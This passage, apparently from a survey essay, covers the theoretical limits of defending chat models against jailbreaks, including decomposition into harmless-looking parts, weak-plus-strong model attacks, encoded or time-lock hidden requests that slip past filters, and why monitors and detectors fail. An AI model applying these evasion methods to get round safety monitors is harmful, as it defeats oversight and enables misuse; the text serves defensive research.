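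How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second mathematical model, every number in the input is exactly +1 or −1 before the attack. A classifier can undo small changes by rounding, so it needs no extra examples. This may explain why networks learn to resist small changes to handwritten digits, which are mostly black and white, much more easily than small changes to photographs.

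The extra examples may not all need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts: ordinary mistakes and answers that change when the input is altered. Measuring whether an answer changes doesn't require knowing the right answer, so unlabelled data can reduce the second part. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can sometimes widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

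These results apply to chat models only by analogy, because the proofs assume a limit on how much an attacker can change each number in the input, and text has no agreed equivalent. The closest counterpart to Zhai and colleagues' method would be training a model to treat paraphrases of a request alike, without labelling the request. This might help against new wording, but it would help less against a new technique, because attacks that use it may not be paraphrases of anything in the training data.

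### Harm made from harmless pieces

More training examples don't help when the text of a request gives no sign of harm. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock and differ only in what they plan to do with the answer.

An attacker can also divide a forbidden task into permitted parts. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. In the homework example, a pupil might ask separate general questions about each step of a problem and put the answers together. If the helper should answer each of these questions, refusing any of them is a false refusal. However, the attacker needs to know how to combine the parts, and may not know this. In the extreme case, where the model supplies only single letters, the attacker must already know the text they want to spell.

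*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six parts each and ran three existing safety classifiers on every part separately. The classifiers labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. These labels are mostly correct, since the parts were designed to be harmless on their own. The classifiers failed to stop the tasks because they evaluated only one part at a time.

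An attacker can use a second model for the suspicious steps. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who runs a weak model locally and has access to a stronger, guarded one. The strong model answers difficult but innocent-looking questions, and the weak model assembles the results. The benchmark needs tasks too hard for the weak model alone, since otherwise the attacker would gain nothing from the guarded model. The paper argues for monitors that connect requests across conversations.

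A monitor of this kind still has to be told what to look for, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance. The benchmark also scores monitors on timing and gives no credit for flagging a conversation too early. Otherwise, a monitor could look successful by flagging every conversation at the start.

Connecting requests is much harder when attackers can change identity. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that, for a fixed attack with no retries, the best possible balance between stopping attacks and serving honest users depends entirely on how honest requests for the same capabilities are grouped. A service can learn which combinations of requests are normal for honest customers if they have lasting, recognisable accounts, but it cannot connect requests if each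 one arrives under a new, indistinguishable identity.

Researchers tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same capabilities. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy, including one that was told exactly which operation each request served, either failed to stop the attacks or refused too much. On kinds of task the defence had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded within two. These results apply to services where identities are easy to obtain and impossible to link. A company that verifies its customers is in a much better position.

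### Behaviours that training makes rare but not impossible

Several mathematical results seem to show that complete protection is impossible. Each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real service.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a chat model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

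Here P gives the probability of any text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before the model reads a prompt. Safety training makes α very small. But reading a prompt s changes the weights, and the odds in favour of the bad part become

( α / (1 − α) ) × ( P₋(s) / P₊(s) )

A prompt that the bad part would be much more likely to write therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two parts remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence written in the style of the bad part multiplies the odds by at least e^β on average. They prove that some prompt of about

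(1/β) ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences brings the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose log(1/α) is 20, which makes α about two in a billion, and β is 5. Four sentences multiply the odds of the bad part by e²⁰, making the two parts equally likely. A fifth makes the bad part about 150 times as likely as the good one. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by only about 1.4 sentences. Asking the model for n answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds log(n)/β sentences.

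The researchers estimated values in this range for Llama models, using behaviours such as disagreeableness. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly, then prompted the normal version with the copy's sentences. The normal version's behaviour changed after a few sentences. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorem doesn't show that an attacker can find such a prompt for any forbidden request. The proof draws the prompt from the bad part of the model, which nobody can isolate, so the experiment used a fine-tuned copy of the model instead. Being disagreeable is also different from giving detailed technical help, which a model may be unable to do. The theorem covers only a model with fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out blocking the attack with a separate filter that detects several sentences of bad behaviour in the prompt. Wolf and colleagues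 note that limiting prompt length could help in theory, because better-behaved models take longer prompts to misalign.

### Detection and classification are about equally hard

A detector has only a limited advantage over a robust model, even though it can reject an altered input without working out the right answer. Tramèr (2021) proves this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* by showing how to turn a detector that handles changes of size up to ε into a classifier that handles changes of size up to ε/2.

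Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts. The search can always find one because the original x is within that distance. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector correctly labels every input it accepts within ε of x, so the classifier can use the detector's label for that input.

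The search would take far too long in practice, but researchers can use the proof to check published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 image detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% under attack implied a classifier with the same accuracy against changes half as large, but the best known classifier reached only 30% against changes of that size. Most of the original papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

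The proof doesn't rule out detecting attacks on chat services. It relies on a measure of distance between inputs, and a jailbreak can be very far from the plain request by any simple measure of text. It also allows detectors to handle changes twice as large as classifiers can. For chat models, the proof is mainly a reason to doubt any simple detector with a near-perfect score against fixed attacks, and later adaptive tests confirmed that doubt.

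### Filters that know less than the model or the user

Wei and colleagues suggest that a safety mechanism has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. For example, a filter that can't read an encoding can't recognise a harmful request written in it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this idea in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, using a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle.

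A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver squares a number t times in a row and finds the remainder when the result is divided by n. With a starting number of 2, n = 77 and t = 1,000,000, solving it directly takes a million squarings. The puzzle's maker, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, can use a shortcut from number theory to get the answer, 9, with four squarings. Real puzzles use an n so large that solvers can't find its factors.

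A language model writes by choosing at random among likely words. Ball and colleagues have one write a prompt, but replace the random numbers behind its choices with an encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution unlocks it. The encrypted material looks random, so the prompt looks ordinary. A specially built model recovers the hidden numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and follows the request. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell such prompts from innocent ones.

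The theorem proves that some models can't be protected by a fast prompt filter, but those models are built to cooperate with the attack. It doesn't show that an ordinary chat model would find and obey a hidden request. It also doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, or to a probe that reads the model's activations. Ball and colleagues accept that their construction is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. They prove a similar result for output filters, even ones slower than the model, but that result relies on an artificial definition of harm that depends on solving a hidden puzzle.

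Glukhov and colleagues reach a related result with a simpler argument. They assume that a user may know a secret code, the model can write in any code, and the filter checks only the answer. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter can block every forbidden answer only by blocking everything. But an exchange classifier also checks the conversation, where the user normally has to explain the code. Disguises can also make the answers worse, as they did for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests.

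Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical problem and is still useful, though it misses some malware.

### The case for slowing attackers down

None of these results rules out a defence that makes attacks too slow, expensive or risky to be worthwhile. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often monitor users and restrict access to manage risks they can't eliminate.

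Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account suspended. On average, an attacker will need 1,000 attempts and lose about 50 accounts. Losing that many accounts is a nuisance if they are free, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity.

There is some evidence that defences can make attacks take more effort. Anthropic's testers needed more queries to find a high-risk vulnerability in the cascade with a probe than in the older pair of classifiers, though the counts are small. Some theoretical attacks also require a great deal of effort. Glukhov and colleagues describe a worst case in which a filter permits only two possible answers and the user extracts forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 separate conversations, which a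 service could easily notice.

The time it takes to find a universal jailbreak can be a misleading measure of security, because the first attacker can share it. If a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and works 10,000 times before the developer blocks it, that is six minutes of work per use. If the developer blocks it after ten uses, the figure rises to 100 hours. Fast patching therefore matters as much as a strong initial defence, but it can start only when somebody notices the attack.

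A service can also apply its strictest filters to a few dangerous subjects and accept more risk elsewhere, as Anthropic does. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version of this approach, in which the model accepts only approved prompt templates. The developer could in principle check every possible exchange, but the model would be little more than a lookup table. For agents, they propose access controls that keep untrusted text away from sensitive tools and data, so that a successful injection can do less damage.

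Rando and colleagues discuss several optimistic arguments. One is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than making image classifiers robust, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not answer every altered input correctly. They reply that forbidden knowledge can take many forms, including answers to harmless-looking questions. Another argument is that layers of safeguards may reduce the risk enough even without a guarantee. They agree that such systems protect users, but warn that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test. They also accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see much less progress against the strongest attacks than against average ones.

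### Evidence that would decide between these views

Both sides can accept that a perfect defence is unlikely. They disagree about whether attacks will become steadily harder or whether attackers will respond to each patch by moving to another weakness that is about as easy to exploit.

A repeated contest could test this. Skilled attackers would try to break a complete service, the developer would patch each successful attack, and the attackers would start again. If the time and money needed to get a useful forbidden answer kept rising, that would support the case for slowing attackers down. If they stayed flat while the list of patches grew, the defence would only be removing known attacks. The false refusal rate would have to stay fixed, because the developer could otherwise make attacks slower and more expensive by refusing more honest requests.

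The attackers would also need to be free, as real ones are, to open many accounts, divide tasks into harmless parts and develop attacks on other models before trying them on the service. The service would record how many attackers it detected before their first success and how long each patch took. To measure generalisation, the developer would have to keep whole techniques and channels out of training, since rewording known attacks would test only the easiest kind of novelty.

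A defence that detects and blocks a new attack within a day might be enough against a fraudster who needs thousands of answers. For someone who needs a single set of instructions for a weapon, the important measure is how much effort the first successful attack takes.
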